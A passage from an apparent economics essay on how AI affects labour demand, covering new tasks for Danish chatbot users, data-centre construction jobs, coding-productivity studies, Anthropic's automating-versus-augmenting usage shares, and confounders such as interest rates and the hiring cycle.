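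Workers who took on these tasks had the same earnings growth as comparable non-users, and their employers did not expand. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that firms absorbed AI by reorganising work. In the model's terms, workers may have gained some tasks and lost others within the same job, or the new tasks may take up too little of the working week to matter yet. A survey cannot distinguish these explanations if it counts the people with new tasks but not the hours those tasks take.

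Chatbot users also moved between occupations more often. By December 2024, they worked more in their most recent occupation than non-users did, by about 4% of a full-time job. Users who switched had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes, though people often change occupation for better pay. The difference between users and non-users was clearest for moves into IT support and office work. AI may have made these existing occupations easier to enter, so this resembles expertise-levelling more than reinstatement.

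New job titles and roles have also appeared. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report growing demand for AI-specific work in China and on online platforms. Nobody has yet counted American workers in AI-related titles in a way that allows comparison with displacement. The Census index of job titles will be slow to show the new work.

### Building data centres

AI has clearly created work in construction. Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction exposed to data centres is 319,000 higher than if it had followed the wider construction trend since 2022. The estimate was 212,000 in June 2026, so it grew by about 18,000 a month in the second half of the year. That is more than the 11,000 jobs a month Goldman thought AI was removing elsewhere.

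The 208,000 layoffs can't be subtracted from the 319,000 construction jobs because the two figures measure different things. The layoff figure is a running total of announcements, and many of the workers affected have since found other jobs. The construction figure is an estimate of how many extra people are at work at one moment, and it includes jobs created by anything besides AI that made this kind of building grow faster than the rest.

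Most of these jobs involve tasks that electricians, steelworkers and concrete crews already did in warehouses and factories. Some tasks may be new, such as installing unfamiliar cooling systems, but the estimate does not count them separately. In the model, the extra jobs come from investment in building the capital that AI runs on, not from reinstatement, and they would not raise the offset ratio.

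The difference affects how long the jobs last. Construction work ends when the building is finished, so keeping 319,000 people employed takes a steady flow of new projects, and adding jobs takes a growing one. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion (2.1% of GDP) above its 2022 level. If it levelled off, construction would no longer add jobs to offset losses elsewhere. The new jobs also suit different people, so a graduate who cannot find work in marketing is unlikely to become an electrician quickly.

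### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to look for the productivity effect, because AI has changed it more than almost any other occupation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests.

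The company came close to its target after ten months. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with further use. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The changes developers made also became larger, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI. A company with unlimited access to AI tools is also probably a favourable case.

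Much of the extra work fell on code reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled in less than a year, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did. Code review is not a new task, but its automation suggests that people may not keep the work of supervising AI.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) ask how much of the extra code becomes usable software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and match each one who adopts an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when developers also use interactive agents, and 180% when they add autonomous agents. The next table gives the effect of all three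 kinds of tool at each stage of the work. The last column, calculated by simple division, gives the labour that the same output would need if developers' whole job sped up by that much.

| Stage | Output per developer, compared with before | Labour needed for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 6% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 36% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 40% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 67% |
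| Releases | 1.3 times | 77% |

An estimate based on releases implies that companies could make the same software with 23% fewer developers, compared with 64% fewer for an estimate based on commits. The estimates differ because people still have to review, combine and launch what AI writes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, so a lot of extra code replaces very little of the later work. This limits displacement for now, and also limits the productivity effect.

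Customers may not want much more software either. Developers have launched more new apps since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. A growing share of new apps don't find even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to discover them. The marketplaces also don't include the software that companies buy or write for their own use.

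Weak demand for software changes which industries gain from the productivity effect. If a company uses AI to make apps that nobody opens, it has produced nothing of value and there is no productivity effect. If it uses AI to make the same apps as before with fewer developers, customers or shareholders spend the savings on other things, so labour demand falls in programming and rises in other industries. Developers' employment would grow only if customers wanted much more software as it got cheaper, and there was little sign of that in the app marketplaces.

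In March 2026, Goldman still found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between AI adoption and productivity, according to Fortune (2026). The measured losses so far are small, but so are the productivity gains that would offset them in the model.

### What "augmenting" means in usage data

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts the use of its Claude models into automating and augmenting. Broadly, a user who hands over a whole task is automating, and one who works through it with Claude is augmenting. The augmenting share rose from 47% in 2025 to 52%. This does not by itself show a move toward human-complementing AI, because the label describes only how a person and a chatbot divide the work in a conversation.

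We can't infer the effect on labour demand from whether a use of Claude is classed as augmenting or automating. A lawyer who spends an hour refining a contract with Claude is augmenting, but if the contract used to take two lawyers a day, the firm may need fewer lawyers. A shopkeeper who has Claude write a product description in one go is automating, but the shop might never have paid anyone to write one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now call their own measure "complementary usage" instead of "augmenting", because "labour-augmenting" has a different meaning in growth theory.

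The overall share is also a rough summary. Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, found that 5% of tasks accounted for 59% of four million interactions with Claude. A change in how programmers work could therefore move the overall share even if no one else changed. Coverage also differs between releases, as the March 2025 data include only the consumer app, while later releases also cover companies that connect Claude to their own software.

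The automating and augmenting labels still help predict differences in employment between occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment growth among workers aged 22–25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations whose automating share was one standard deviation higher. In the later data, the difference was about 8 points. Employment of workers over 40 was about 1.5 to 2.4 points higher in occupations with a higher augmenting share, but there was no clear difference for young workers.

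Employment fell in occupations where people used AI to replace tasks and held up where they used it to help them work. This is the closest the American data come to supporting the case for steering, but it compares different occupations. People may automate more in jobs with simple entry-level work, and those jobs could have been shrinking for other reasons. The comparison does not show that giving the same workers a different tool would have saved their jobs.

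### What the data cannot yet separate

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so a slowdown in hiring from higher borrowing costs would look much like an effect of AI. The gap for young workers kept widening after rates had peaked, which counts against interest rates as the explanation. But the measure of interest-rate sensitivity that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

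The hiring cycle is harder to rule out. American firms have been hiring few people and laying off few, which hurts first-time job seekers most. The cycle could also be hiding displacement. In Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If they do again, a calm labour market in 2026 is weak evidence that AI will displace few people.

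Slow adoption would also keep the effects small for now. Only 25% of American workplaces use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Goldman, although more than 60% do in computing and publishing. The small effects could mean that AI complements workers, or that most firms have barely started using it. Better data on which firms adopt AI would help distinguish these explanations, provided researchers can also account for firms that stop hiring before they adopt it.

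None of these studies compares a tool designed to complement workers with one designed to replace them in the same job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang come closest. In their model, autocomplete makes a programmer's own work more productive, while autonomous agents write the code and leave the programmer to review it. But the developers added agents to the tools they already had, and the study measures output rather than employment or pay. The experiment with language models compared using one as a sounding board with using it as a ghostwriter, but it measured the quality of the work.

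In a direct test, a company would give some teams an assistant that works through tasks with them, and other teams an agent that completes the tasks alone. Both tools could use the same model. Researchers would then need to follow hiring, headcount and pay through the company's next few budgets. A test in one company would still miss what happens at rival firms, so researchers would have to run it in many companies or regions to learn much about total labour demand.
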